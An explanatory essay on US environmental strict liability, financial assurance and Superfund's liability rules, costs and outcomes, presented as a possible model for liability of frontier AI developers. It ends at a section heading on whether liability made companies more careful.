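# Environmental strict liability and financial assurance as a model for AI

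## Strict liability, insolvent defendants and security posted in advance

The United States uses strict liability and financial assurance to put the cost of pollution on polluters. Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm one causes even if one took reasonable care. Financial assurance is proof, given in advance, that money will be available for later harm or cleanup. For example, a mining company posts a bond before it digs, and a tanker owner shows evidence of insurance before the ship trades in American waters. Congress wrote one or both into many of the country's main pollution statutes, including the Superfund law of 1980 on contaminated sites and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, and agencies apply them alongside ordinary permits. The record of these laws is now relevant to AI policy because a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) could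 cause a catastrophe costing far more than it could pay, as *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) argues.

### Liability with and without fault

If a filling station's underground tank rusts through and leaks fuel towards a neighbour's well, a negligence rule makes the owner pay only for carelessness. The neighbour has to show, for example, that the owner skipped the pressure tests or ignored a shortfall in the fuel records. Under strict liability, the neighbour only has to show that the fuel came from that tank, and even a careful owner pays. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, put the typical cost of a small leak in the early to mid-1990s at $60,000 to $100,000.

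Now suppose that two companies owned the station in turn and the tank leaked under both. With joint and several liability, the government can collect the whole bill from either company. The one that pays then has a claim against the other for the other's share, which lawyers call contribution. If the other company has dissolved, that claim is worthless and the company that paid bears the whole bill. Retroactive liability covers acts that predate the law imposing it, so an owner who sold the station in 1975 could owe money under a 1980 statute.

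Liability under Superfund, formally CERCLA, is strict, joint and several, and retroactive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Liability Under the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA)* (2021). The law excludes petroleum, so the station's fuel would fall under other laws. Boyd (2001), in *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations*, points out that retroactive liability cannot deter, since nobody takes precautions against a law they do not foresee. The case for it rests on who ought to pay for old damage.

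### The judgment-proof problem

All these rules depend on the defendant being able to pay. Many filling stations are small businesses, and a serious leak can easily cost more than the station will ever earn. Boyd cites an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) study of 40 medium-sized landfill companies, 37 of which had obligations larger than their net worth. Pollution is often discovered decades after it occurs, and by then the owners may have sold the assets and dissolved the company. In bankruptcy, environmental claims generally have no priority over other debts.

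Economists call a party that cannot pay its full damages "judgment-proof". The standard analysis is by Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A firm chooses how much to spend on care, *x*. More care lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *L*. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

*x + p(x) × L*.

A firm with assets *A* cannot lose more than *A*, however large the judgment. It therefore minimises

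*x + p(x) × min(L, A)*,

where min(*L*, *A*) is the smaller of the two amounts. When *A* is below *L*, the firm treats a disaster as if it cost only *A*. The poorer the firm, the less care it takes, and below some level of wealth it may take none.

Suppose that spending $5m a year on care cuts the yearly chance of a $1bn accident from 2% to 1%. Expected harm falls from $20m a year to $10m, so the care is worth its cost to society. But a firm with $100m in assets can lose no more than that, so its own expected payment falls only from $2m a year to $1m, and it skips the care. The precaution saves a firm 1% of what it stands to lose each year, so only a firm with more than $500m in assets would save more than the $5m it spends.

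Low assets also distort a firm's decision to enter the business. The firm with $100m in assets expects to pay $2m a year for accidents, so it will run an operation that earns $3m a year while imposing $20m of expected harm on other people. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility that builds a nuclear plant because it can lose no more than its assets.

Negligence encourages care somewhat better. If courts treat the $5m precaution as the standard of reasonable care, a firm that takes it owes nothing after an accident. Care then saves the firm an expected 2% of its assets, and the threshold for taking care drops from $500m to $250m. But careful firms never pay for the remaining $10m of expected harm, so too many of them may enter the business. MacMinn (2002) replied in *On the Judgment Proof Problem* that the comparison between the two rules depends on whether care requires spending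 money or, as Shavell had assumed, only effort. Victims can't collect money that a firm has already spent on care. That matters little in this example, because the firm would still have $95m at stake instead of $100m.

Firms also have some choice over how many assets they hold. Boyd cites a 1990 study in which Ringleb and Wiggins compared industries by riskiness and attributed a 20% rise in the number of small American corporations between 1967 and 1980 to the wish to avoid liability.

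### Why the price of cover matters

A firm with $100m in assets will not voluntarily buy $1bn of insurance, because nine-tenths of the premium would go towards losses that would otherwise fall on others. The law can require the firm to carry this cover, but how much that affects the care it takes depends on how the insurer sets the premium.

If the insurer can observe care and charges for expected losses, the premium is $20m for a careless firm and $10m for a careful one. A $5m precaution then saves the firm $10m in premiums, so the firm takes it whatever its assets. If the insurer cannot tell careful firms from careless ones, it charges them all the same premium, and the precaution saves the firm nothing. The firm then has less reason to take care than it had without insurance, because it no longer risks losing its own $100m.

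| Yearly cost in the example | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Takes care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To society | $20m | $15m | It should |
| To a firm with $100m, uninsured | $2m | $6m | No |
| To the same firm with $1bn of cover, premium tracks risk | $20m | $15m | Yes |
| To the same firm with $1bn of cover, flat premium of $20m | $20m | $25m | No |

Even the flat premium has the merit of closing businesses that cannot earn $20m a year. But compulsory insurance can also shut out firms that ought to operate. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that some firms' benefits exceed their expected harm, yet they cannot pay the premium up front, for instance because their income arrives later. The best level of required cover may therefore be less than the full harm. A minimum asset requirement is cruder, since it bars any firm that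 could afford the expected loss but not the actual one. However, it does not weaken the incentive to take care, and Shavell finds that it can work better than compulsory insurance where insurers cannot observe what their customers do.

Fuel tanks provided a good test of whether pricing insurance by risk reduces leaks. In the late 1980s new federal rules required tank owners to prove they could pay for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds that provided this cover at a price unrelated to a station's risk. By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund, but Michigan closed its own and left owners to buy private insurance, which cost less for safer tanks. The share of Michigan tanks that leaked then fell by more than 20% relative to neighbouring states that kept their funds. Yin and colleagues estimate that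 this prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400m in cleanup costs.

The comparison is fairly clean because owners everywhere preferred a subsidised fund if they could get it, so the careful ones had not sorted themselves into private insurance beforehand. But tanks are an easy case for insurers, who can check a tank's age and material and use thousands of past leaks to set a price. They lack such information for rare accidents and new technologies. Small oil drillers in Texas likewise broke fewer water-protection rules after an insurance mandate in 2001, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

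### The forms of security

Insurance is only one way to satisfy an assurance rule, and most programmes let the operator choose among several. Boyd separates obligations that are certain from those that are not. A landfill's owner will have to cap and monitor the site, and a bond can guarantee that work. The landfill may also contaminate the groundwater, but that is uncertain and so calls for insurance.

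| Form | Who bears the loss if the operator fails | Who watches the operator | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash deposit or trust fund | The operator, from money already set aside; the public, for anything not yet paid in | The regulator, which also checks the payments | High, because it ties up capital |
| Letter of credit: a bank's promise to pay the regulator on demand | The bank, which can then pursue the operator | The bank | Fees of up to about 1% of the amount, often with collateral |
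| Surety bond: a third party's promise to pay if the operator defaults | The surety company, which can then pursue the operator | The surety | About 1% to 3% of the amount a year in the 1990s, often with collateral |
| Insurance | The insurer, up to the policy limit, even if the operator is solvent | The insurer | Varies with risk; about $400 a year for a fuel tank in the late 1990s |
| Corporate guarantee (a parent's or affiliate's promise) or self-bond (the operator's own) | The public, if the company behind the promise fails | The regulator alone | Almost nothing |
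| Pooled fund | Everyone who pays into the fund, or taxpayers | Whoever runs the fund, usually a public agency | A fee or tax, often the same for all |

Pooled funds cover coal mines as well as fuel tanks. EHS Daily Advisor, a trade publication, describes an arrangement in which mine operators post security for less than the full cost of restoring their land and pay a fee on each ton of coal into a pool, which funds the restoration of any land they abandon.

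GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, compared most of these forms of financial assurance in 2005 and found that the cheapest for companies were generally the riskiest for the government. Companies therefore have a constant incentive to choose the riskier forms. They prefer to give only their own promise to pay, and they lobby for looser tests of who may do so.

Boyd criticized such promises most sharply. Nobody sets any money aside, so after a bankruptcy the regulator has to compete with the other creditors. The company's finances can also collapse faster than it has to report them. Under the hazardous waste rules, a company that no longer passed the financial test had until 90 days after the end of its financial year to say so, and then another 120 days to find other security. Dow Corning, a chemicals company, went from an AA credit rating to bankruptcy between 1994 and 1995, largely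 because of lawsuits over breast implants. It still claimed to pass the test for a waste site in Michigan by leaving the implant liabilities out of its figures. A company whose finances are failing has to look for a bond just when sureties least want to sell one. Environmental Protection's *GAO Recommends Eliminating Coal Mine Operators' Self-Bonding* (2018) reported that auditors later made much the same complaint about coal companies.

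Security from a third party has weaknesses too. Some "insurers" are captives, subsidiaries that a company sets up to insure itself, and a captive is weakest when its parent is in trouble. Boyd mentions one whose assets were largely a debt owed by the parent. Insurance policies may exclude the harm the regulator cares about, or cover only claims made while the policy is in force, which is a poor fit for pollution that takes decades to appear. Where operators may pay into a trust fund gradually, they can go bankrupt before it is full.

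Sureties also fail. Between 1982 and 1986, 10 to 15 sureties for surface mines became insolvent, leaving $36m of bonds unfunded. In 2000 the US Treasury removed a larger surety, Frontier Insurance, from its list of approved sureties. Safety-Kleen, a waste company that relied on Frontier for about half its security, was bankrupt and could not replace the bonds. The EPA could have closed the company's sites, but that would have cut off income that might have paid for their cleanup.

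The security may also be too small, because operators who estimate their own cleanup costs have an incentive to underestimate them. In one EPA study, 89 of 100 landfill estimates were too low, by about $450m in total.

Boyd still firmly favoured assurance. Cover was on sale at modest prices in almost every market, the mass closures that industries had predicted did not happen, and the usual alternative was for taxpayers to pay. This is good evidence that assurance is affordable, but weaker evidence that it provides enough money. Boyd's longest record was from mining, where bonds had often fallen well short of the cost of restoring the land, and most of the landfill bills were still decades away. *Rethinking the Function of Financial Assurance for End-of-Life Obligations*, a later work on energy sites, describes many assurance rules in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom as failing.

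### Where permits fit

Permits and technical standards set rules of conduct in advance, and liability and assurance deal with the harm that remains. Federal rules required leak detection on existing fuel tanks by December 1993 and protection against corrosion by December 1998, whether or not a tank had ever leaked. Some tanks still leak, and no regulator can write a rule for every useful precaution. Shavell argues that a firm that only has to obey safety rules does not pay for the accidents that happen anyway, so the rules alone will not keep it out of a business that does more harm than good. Rules of conduct are also less effective against firms that cannot pay. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) concludes that small firms avoid fines by going bankrupt, and that when enforcement is weak, firms ignore orders to manage their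 risks. Regulators can combine the tools by making security a condition of the permit.

A regime of strict liability and financial assurance can be judged by whether it led operators to take more care or give up work too dangerous to insure, and by whether the money was there when the cleanup fell due. It can succeed at one and fail at the other. A pooled fund with a flat fee may settle every claim without preventing any leaks. A demanding insurer may prevent many accidents, but its policy limit may still leave most of the cost of a very large one unpaid.

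## Superfund's liability rules: who pays and how the bill is divided

In the late 1970s, residents of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, learned that chemicals from an old industrial dump were seeping into their homes. Congress had passed several laws to limit pollution but had not settled who should clean up past pollution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Environmental Remediation Under the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act* (2025). Congress settled that question in December 1980 with CERCLA, nicknamed Superfund after the trust fund it created. Lawmakers believed the country had 30,000 to 50,000 badly managed waste sites. To spare taxpayers the cost, they made almost everyone involved with a site liable for cleaning it up.

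### Who is liable, and for what

The Act covers four classes of people and companies, which official documents call "potentially responsible parties":

- the current owner or operator of the site;
- anyone who owned or operated it when the disposal took place;
- anyone who arranged for the disposal or treatment of a hazardous substance there (an "arranger", typically the company that produced the waste);
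- anyone who transported the waste and chose the site.

The Act deals with dump operators who cannot pay mainly by holding arrangers liable. A chemical company that hires a contractor to take its waste away remains liable for it. If the contractor goes bankrupt, the government can collect from the company, which therefore has a reason to choose a careful contractor.

To win a claim, the government must show that a facility released a hazardous substance, or threatened to, and that someone had to spend money responding. Liability is strict, so a company that sent some of the waste found at a site is liable even if it followed industry standards, as the EPA's *Superfund Liability* explains.

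A defendant has only three defences: an act of God, an act of war, and the conduct of a third party with whom it had no contract. The Congressional Research Service adds that the event must be the sole cause of the release, and that a defendant who blames a third party must have guarded against what that party might foreseeably do. A company cannot normally use the third-party defence to blame a waste contractor it hired, because the two had a contract.

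The bill can include the cost of cleanup, injury to natural resources and public health studies. It does not include illness, medical costs or damage to private property, so people who live near a site have to rely on other laws, mostly state laws. In terms of Shavell's model, Superfund by itself charges a polluter for only part of the harm *L*, even when the polluter is solvent.

The EPA can clean up a site itself and sue the responsible parties for the cost or, if the site may pose an imminent and substantial danger, order them to do the work. A company that defies an order risks fines and punitive damages. A company that obeys and can later show that it was not liable may seek reimbursement from the trust fund.

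The agency's policy is to seek a settlement before it does either. A company that settles can obtain a promise that the government will not sue it again over the same release. It is also protected from other polluters' contribution claims over the matters the settlement covers. Holding out is risky because the remaining companies may have to make up the difference if the early settlers paid too little.

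### What Congress left to the courts

The Act's liability section does not contain the words "strict" or "joint and several". Earlier drafts did, but the Senate removed them on 24 November 1980, and the House accepted the change on 3 December. Liability remained strict because Congress cross-referenced the standard in section 311 of the Clean Water Act, which courts had already read as strict.

Joint and several liability was harder to settle. Carl Rubin, a federal judge in Ohio, considered it in *United States v. Chem-Dyne Corp* (1983). The government had sued 24 companies to recover what it had spent on Chem-Dyne, a waste treatment site in Hamilton. The site held about 608,000 pounds of waste from 289 generators and transporters, and some of the waste had mixed. The defendants asked for an early ruling that none of them could be held liable for the full cost. They quoted Senator Jesse Helms,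 who had argued that joint and several liability would be unfair to companies that had contributed very little, and that deleting the term from the bill had removed such liability from the law.

Rubin gave little weight to Helms, who had opposed the bill, and more to its sponsors, who had said they wanted courts to settle the matter under common law. He concluded that Congress had removed the reference to joint and several liability so that judges would not have to apply it at sites where it would be unjust. A defendant pays only for the part of the harm it caused if it can prove that there is a reasonable basis for dividing the harm. Otherwise, it is liable for all of it. Rubin also insisted on a single federal rule, because otherwise dumpers would move to the states with the most lenient laws.

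The burden of proof matters a great deal at an old dump because records are often missing, chemicals react with each other, and some are far more toxic or mobile than others. A company that proves it sent 2% of the drums has not proved that it caused 2% of the harm. Rubin did not impose joint and several liability on the Chem-Dyne defendants, but he refused to rule it out before the facts were clear. Federal appeals courts later adopted the same approach.

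Suppose three companies each contributed a third of the waste at a site that costs $30m to clean up, and one of them is bankrupt. If the two solvent companies prove the harm is divisible, they pay $10m each, and the public pays the remaining $10m, called an "orphan share". If the harm is indivisible, the government can collect all $30m from either solvent company. That company can then seek contribution from the other, and a judge divides the cost as seems fair, considering factors such as the amount and toxicity of each company's waste, how careless each was and how much each gained from the disposal. An even split would leave them paying $15m each.

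Joint and several liability also gives every paying company a reason to look for others to sue, which adds to Superfund's legal costs.

Courts also applied the Act to dumping that took place before 1980, much of which had been legal at the time. Companies objected that this violated their constitutional right to due process. In *United States v. Monsanto Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court rejected the objection. It reasoned that the Act deals with contamination that still exists, and that Congress could rationally charge the cost to companies that had profited from cheap disposal. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a retroactive charge on a former coal company for miners' health benefits, but lower courts have declined to extend that decision to Superfund. Congress did limit retroactive liability for damage to natural resources, which goes back only to 1980.

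### The Arvin case: arrangers and apportionment

The Supreme Court's *Burlington Northern & Santa Fe Railway Co. v. United States* (2009) is the leading case on both arrangers and apportionment. Brown & Bryant, a distributor of farm chemicals, opened in Arvin, California, in 1960 on 3.8 acres. In 1975 it expanded onto an adjoining 0.9 acres leased from two railway companies. Over 28 years, pesticides and weedkiller leaked from its equipment, and contaminated water drained into a pond and a sump, both unlined until 1979. Investigators found a plume of polluted groundwater that threatened a potential source of drinking water.

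By 1989 Brown & Bryant was insolvent. The federal and Californian governments took over the cleanup and had spent more than $8m by 1998. They sought the money from the railways, which owned part of the land, and from Shell, which had supplied the pesticide D-D.

#### Why Shell was not an arranger

Shell knew that its product was leaking. In the mid-1960s it began requiring distributors to store D-D in bulk instead of in 55-gallon drums, and the corrosive chemical rusted their tanks and eroded the valves. More spilled during deliveries, when the buckets under the hoses overflowed or someone knocked them over. The appeals court held that Shell was an arranger because it had organised deliveries that it knew would leak.

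The Supreme Court disagreed by eight votes to one, holding that a company arranges for disposal only if it intends disposal to happen. A company that pays someone to take away spent chemicals is clearly an arranger, but one that sells a useful product is not an arranger merely because the buyer, without its knowledge, disposes of the product badly. In cases between these extremes, courts have to examine what the seller intended. Knowledge of spills can be evidence of intent, but is not enough by itself. Shell had given its distributors safety manuals, offered discounts to those that improved their equipment and later required them to have an engineer inspect their sites, which suggested that it did not want the spills.

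Justice Ginsburg dissented because she thought Shell had enough control over the deliveries to have done more than know about the leaks. Shell had switched to bulk delivery because it was cheaper and had specified the equipment for unloading the chemical, and spills had occurred at every delivery for more than 20 years.

The two positions give suppliers different incentives. The appeals court counted Shell's safety advice and supervision as evidence against it, so a supplier could have reduced its legal risk by taking less interest in how customers handled its products. The Supreme Court counted similar efforts in Shell's favour. But its ruling also allows a supplier to save money by using a delivery method it knows is leaky and leave the cleanup to a customer that cannot pay for it.

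#### How the railways' share came to 9%

The railways were liable simply because they owned part of the site, so the remaining question was how much they owed. The trial judge heard six weeks of evidence in 1999 and gave judgment four years later. Neither side gave the judge much help with that question, because the railways denied all responsibility and the governments refused to accept that the harm might be divisible.

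The judge therefore worked out a share from three figures. The railways' land made up 19% of the site. Brown & Bryant had leased it for 13 years, or 45% of the time it was in business. Only two of the three main chemicals had caused contamination on that land that required cleanup, and these two accounted for about two-thirds of such contamination across the whole site. The calculation was

*0.19 × 0.45 × 0.66 ≈ 0.056*.

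The judge rounded this up to 6%, then raised it by half, to 9%, to allow for errors. A separate estimate of spills of Shell's products put Shell's share at 6%.

The appeals court objected that land area and time do not measure pollution, since the worst spill may happen on a small plot in a short time. It accepted that the harm could be divided in theory, but found the records inadequate for doing so and held the railways and Shell jointly and severally liable for all of it.

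The Supreme Court restored the 9% because other evidence supported it. Most of the pollution came from the pond and the sump, in the part of the site farthest from the railways' land, and spills on that land had caused no more than 10% of the total. The Court found less support for the two-thirds figure, but this didn't change the result, because multiplying 19% of the land by 45% of the time, without that figure or the allowance for errors, also gives about 9%.

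| Court | The railways owe | Shell owes | Left for the governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial court, 2003 | 9% | 6% | 85% |
| Appeals court, 2008 | Up to 100%, jointly with Shell | Up to 100%, jointly with the railways | Nothing |
| Supreme Court, 2009 | 9% | Nothing | 91% |

The railways' share of the $8m was about $720,000. They had already spent more than $3m on work that the EPA ordered in 1991, and had sued in 1992 to recover some of it. After 17 years of litigation, the public had to pay most of the bill, although two large railway companies and an oil company could all have paid it.

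The decision gave other defendants a reason to ask for apportionment, but few seem to have obtained it. Appeals courts refused it in 2013 for a former fertiliser plant in Charleston, South Carolina, and in 2018 for Teck, a Canadian smelting company that had discharged slag into the Columbia River. Arvin was unusually easy to divide because one business had used two plots with a clear boundary between them, and the lease had a known starting date. At a dump like Chem-Dyne, where waste from hundreds of companies has mixed, a defendant has much less basis for dividing the harm.

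### Relief for recyclers, small contributors and buyers

Congress has also narrowed the scheme, often because broad liability was discouraging useful activity. In 1996 it gave lenders some protection. In 1999 it exempted companies that sent scrap for recycling, which could previously become liable if the recipient dumped the scrap instead.

In 2002 Congress exempted parties that had contributed only tiny quantities of waste or only ordinary municipal rubbish. The same law protected owners whose land became contaminated from a neighbouring property. Previously, anyone who bought a contaminated site became liable as its current owner, which discouraged developers from buying old industrial land. Under the 2002 law, a buyer can knowingly acquire such a site without becoming liable for the full cleanup. The law also clarified the criteria for "innocent" owners, who had bought land without knowing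 that it was contaminated.

To qualify, buyers must investigate the land's history before buying it, and afterwards take reasonable steps to keep people from harmful exposure. These conditions can be demanding. The company that bought the Charleston fertiliser site to redevelop it lost its protection in the 2013 case, partly because it neglected some old sumps.

### PFAS: new liability for old releases

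These amendments took parties out of the scheme, but in 2024 the EPA brought more in by designating two chemicals, PFOA and PFOS, as hazardous substances. Both belong to PFAS, a family of long-lasting synthetic chemicals that companies have used since the 1940s in products such as cookware, rainproof clothing and firefighting foam. About 800 substances already fell under Superfund because other environmental laws listed them. Bowers (2025) told the Senate in *Examining the Future of PFAS Cleanup and Disposal Policy* that the EPA had never before used its own power under the Act to add one.

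The designation allows the EPA to compel cleanups of PFOA and PFOS, and allows governments and companies to sue for the cost, according to *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA Designation of PFOA and PFOS* (Leopold, Phillips and colleagues, 2026). It does not by itself start a cleanup or make anyone liable. Because liability is retroactive, an airport that sprayed the foam in fire drills in 1975 could have to pay for the cleanup now. Companies that are already cleaning up a site for other reasons may have to clean up PFOA and PFOS there too.

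Seven industry groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce challenged the EPA's Superfund rule on "forever chemicals". The Trump administration reviewed the Biden-era rule, decided in September 2025 to keep it, and defended it in court (Borst 2026, *DC Circuit upholds EPA 'forever chemicals' Superfund rule*). On 18 August 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington unanimously upheld the rule.

The Act lets the EPA list a substance that "may present substantial danger" when released. The industry groups argued that the agency had to show that a release *will* cause substantial danger. The court held that a real possibility is enough if scientific evidence supports it. The groups had not disputed that PFOA and PFOS meet the standard, according to the law firm Nutter's *Environment & Energy Insights (August 2026)*. The court also accepted the EPA's estimate of the costs, despite uncertainty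 about how many sites will need work and who will pay. According to Pillsbury's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's CERCLA Hazardous-Substance Designations for PFAS*, the challengers had until November 2026 to take the case to the Supreme Court unless they first sought a rehearing, and the rule stays in force in the meantime.

Boyd's point that retroactive liability cannot deter applies to foam that an airport sprayed in 1975, but the designation may still influence what companies do today. A company that handles a suspect chemical now knows that the EPA can list the chemical later on evidence of possible harm, and that liability will then cover today's releases. How much this changes the company's behaviour depends on whether it expects to still be in business and solvent when that happens.

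The designation also exposes many organisations that never made the chemicals to liability. The EPA has said it does not intend to pursue farmers, municipal landfills, water utilities, municipal airports or local fire departments for cleanup costs. But Bowers points out that this policy does not bind the states, or companies that have paid for a cleanup and want others to share the cost. The EPA plans to protect the groups it listed through its settlements, since a party that settles is safe from contribution claims.

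The manufacturers may be harder to hold liable because of the Shell ruling. They are liable for releases from their own plants, but probably not for chemicals they sold as useful products and customers then released. An airport could therefore owe money under Superfund for foam whose maker owes nothing. Sellers can still be liable if a sale was really a way to get rid of waste. In 2012, an appeals court held General Electric liable as an arranger for selling scrap insulating fluid to a paint maker.

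States and water suppliers have instead sued PFAS manufacturers under state environmental laws and tort law. In New Jersey, 3M agreed to pay up to $450m, and DuPont and related companies up to $875m, in settlements that still needed court approval in November 2025.

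## What Superfund cost and what it achieved

A company that receives a Superfund bill can try to reduce it by searching for other polluters, arguing with them over who pays how much, resisting the EPA's demands, pressing for a cheaper cleanup or suing its insurers. Money spent this way counts as transaction costs because none of it cleans up a site. By the early 1990s many people believed that Superfund was producing more litigation than cleanup, but few had measured either.

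### How much of the money went on disputes

RAND, an American research institute, made the first detailed estimates of Superfund's transaction costs. Acton, Dixon and colleagues (1992), in *Superfund and Transaction Costs*, studied four insurers and five industrial companies with yearly revenues of more than $20bn. Between 1984 and 1989, transaction costs made up 19% of the industrial companies' spending at 49 sites on the National Priorities List, the EPA's list of the worst sites. They made up 88% of the insurers' outlays between 1986 and 1989, when the insurers were disputing whether old policies covered the cleanups.

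Smaller companies might have fared differently, so Dixon, Drezner and Hammitt, in *Private-Sector Cleanup Expenditures and Transaction Costs at 18 Superfund Sites*, surveyed 108 companies with revenues below $20bn about their spending from 1981 to 1991. They counted as transaction costs legal work, the pay of other staff and consultants who negotiated over liability, and any site studies that a company commissioned to contest the EPA's plans. These costs came to 21% of the companies' spending. But the sample overrepresented companies with large shares of the waste, which tend to spend proportionately less on disputes. After correcting for this with a statistical model, Dixon and colleagues estimated the share for all private parties at the 18 sites at 32%, with a 90% confidence interval of 20% to 44%. *Fixing Superfund* (Dixon, 1994) applied the 32% to the whole list, added the insurers,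 and estimated that transaction costs made up 36% of the $11.3bn that the private sector had spent by the end of 1991.

The Congressional Budget Office produced a lower figure that also covered government spending. Acton (1995), in *Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act*, told the Senate that transaction costs made up 27% of all federal and private spending on Superfund. The government spent $250m to $300m a year on them, and companies and insurers spent about $900m. Acton, who had worked on RAND's first study, thought the 32% from its second was probably too high because half of the 18 sites in that study had more than 50 responsible parties. A representative sample would have included two or three such sites.

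| Study | Whose spending | Period | Transaction costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acton and colleagues | Five very large companies, 49 sites | 1984–1989 | 19% |
| Acton and colleagues | Four insurers | 1986–1989 | 88% |
| Dixon and colleagues | 108 smaller companies, 18 sites | 1981–1991 | 21% |
| Dixon and colleagues | All private responsible parties at the same 18 sites (modelled) | 1981–1991 | 32% |
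| Dixon | All companies and insurers | To 1991 | 36% |
| Acton | Companies, insurers and the federal government | Mid-1990s | 27% |

The National Paint and Coatings Association, a trade group, reported a much higher figure of 71%, but it averaged its members' percentages without weighting them by how much each member spent. Suppose one company spends $9,000 on lawyers and $1,000 on cleanup, and another spends $1m on lawyers and $9m on cleanup. The average of the two companies' legal shares is 50%, but lawyers receive only about 10% of the total money spent.

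Small contributors spent a large share of their money on disputes. In RAND's survey, transaction costs averaged 60% of spending for companies with revenues below $100m and less than 20% for larger ones, mainly because small companies usually had small shares of the waste. A company that sent a few drums to a dump still needed a lawyer, and the lawyer's fee did not shrink in proportion to the cleanup bill. GAO's *Legal Expenses for Cleanup-Related Activities of Major U.S. Corporations* (1994) found the same pattern among 367 large corporations. The median share spent on legal costs was 46% among companies that had only ever been minor contributors and 28% among those with major responsibility at three or more sites.

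The share also falls as a cleanup proceeds, because the parties' disputes come before most of the physical work. Dixon and colleagues estimated it at 51% before the first full study of a site, 39% between that study and the start of the cleanup, and 20% afterwards. Since most sites were at an early stage in 1991, estimates from then overstate the eventual share. Dixon expected it to end up at 23% to 31% of private spending.

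Good records made disputes cheaper. Of the companies GAO surveyed, 72% said that reliable data on who had sent what to a site had moderately or greatly reduced their legal costs. But such data existed at only 170 of the 570 sites where the companies had legal costs of at least $50,000.

### Fewer lawsuits after the mid-1990s

Opponents of joint and several, retroactive liability blamed it for these costs, while its defenders blamed the EPA's management and the insurance disputes. Van Cleve (1995), in *Would the Superfund Response Cost Allocation Procedures Considered by the 103d Congress*, found some support for both views. The economists who had studied the programme attributed most of the cost to the liability rules. But the EPA also seldom used its powers to search for every responsible party, propose a division of the bill and settle early with small contributors. Instead, it usually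 pursued some of the parties and left them to sue the rest.

In 1994, Congress considered but did not pass a bill that would have given each site a neutral allocator to propose shares. The EPA nevertheless began to promote settlements more actively. According to GAO's *Superfund* (2009), the number of new Superfund cases per year fell by almost half between 1994 and 2007. The government settled more cases before going to court, and the average case had fewer defendants. Experts told GAO that settlements were one reason. The EPA was also listing fewer sites, and the courts had resolved several legal questions. Litigation costs may have fallen as a result, but the estimates in the table all predate these changes.

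On Acton's figures, public and private transaction costs came to almost $1.2bn a year in the mid-1990s, or about 37 cents for every dollar that companies, insurers and the government spent on everything else. A tax can raise money more cheaply because nobody has to establish who polluted what, and taxes on oil, chemicals and corporate income helped fund the programme until 1995. But Acton estimated that ending liability for legal disposal before 1987, which could save about $1bn a year in transaction costs, could also leave the government to fund up to $1.6bn a year of cleanup that polluters would otherwise have paid for. Superfund's entire 1995 budget was $1.4bn. The private sector also seemed to do the same work for about 13% less than the government.

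### How many sites are clean, and who paid

The EPA's first list, in 1983, had 406 sites. By the end of September 2025, the agency had removed 459 sites, about a quarter of all those ever listed, and 1,343 remained, according to EPA's *Superfund Remedial Annual Accomplishments Metrics Fiscal Year 2025*. The EPA announced the removal of six more in August 2026 (EPA, 2026).

Removal is a demanding test because the EPA must decide that a site needs no further work. A site counts as "construction complete" once all the equipment and barriers are in place, although its groundwater may need treatment for years. *Testimony of Katherine N. Probst* (2017) reported that 72% of the 1,555 nonfederal sites had reached at least that stage by late 2016. At 7% of them, people could still be exposed to unsafe contamination, and at another 10% the EPA did not know.

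Progress has slowed. An average of 27 non-federal sites a year completed construction between 2000 and 2016, but the average was only 12 a year in the last five years of that period, and only one did in fiscal year 2025. The sites that remain may be more complex, and Superfund's yearly budget fell by 43% in real terms between 2000 and 2016. Of the 403 non-federal sites listed in 1983, 57 were still unfinished in 2017.

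In the early 1990s, responsible parties carried out 72% to 74% of detailed designs and cleanups. Probst found that their share of new cleanup projects ranged from 32% to 77% a year between 2000 and 2016, and was below half in most years after 2004. In fiscal year 2025, they led 20 of the 47 new projects outside federal facilities. These figures count every project equally, although a mine costs far more to clean up than a dry cleaner. They also exclude responsible parties' repayments to the EPA for work it led.

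Since 1980 the EPA has obtained about $52.5bn from responsible and other parties, in commitments to do work and repayments of its own costs. This is large compared with the programme's federal budget, which has usually been between $1bn and $2bn a year. But the commitments are promises, which the EPA values using its own estimates of what cleanups will cost. Acton found that government-led cleanups cost on average 50% more than such estimates. Probst told the Senate that there was little or no information on what companies had spent, so the polluters' exact share of the total cost is unknown.

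### What the cleanups were worth

If people value a cleanup, they should pay more to live near it. *Does Hazardous Waste Matter?* (Greenstone and Gallagher, 2008) used this idea to measure Superfund's benefits. The EPA scores each site for danger, and a score of 28.5 qualifies it for Superfund's cleanup list. The study compared housing around the first 400 sites chosen for cleanup with housing around 290 sites that had narrowly missed the list. The two groups were similar to begin with, so a difference in later prices should reflect the programme. The study found almost no difference in house prices, rents, the number of homes or the population near the sites, and the local benefits appeared to be well below the average cost of $43m per site.

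*Superfund Cleanups and Infant Health* (Currie, Greenstone and Moretti, 2011) looked at births in five large states between 1989 and 2003. It compared mothers who lived within 2km of a site with those who lived 2km to 5km away, before and after the cleanup. Living close to a site before its cleanup was associated with a 20% to 25% higher risk of congenital anomalies.

Greenstone worked on both studies, and their results are compatible. House prices reflect only the risks buyers know about, and a family cannot easily detect a small increase in a rare condition. Buyers may also keep avoiding a neighbourhood with a bad reputation, and some cleanups were unfinished when the housing study ended. The infant-health result is therefore good evidence that house prices leave out part of the benefit. It does not show that the benefit exceeds $43m a site, which depends on how many babies are born nearby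 and the value placed on preventing each case.

The EPA prefers to cite economic activity. It counted more than 10,810 businesses on 739 sites in 2025, with sales of over $69bn. This is weak evidence of benefits, because many of those businesses would have operated elsewhere if the sites had stayed closed.

### Whether liability made companies more careful
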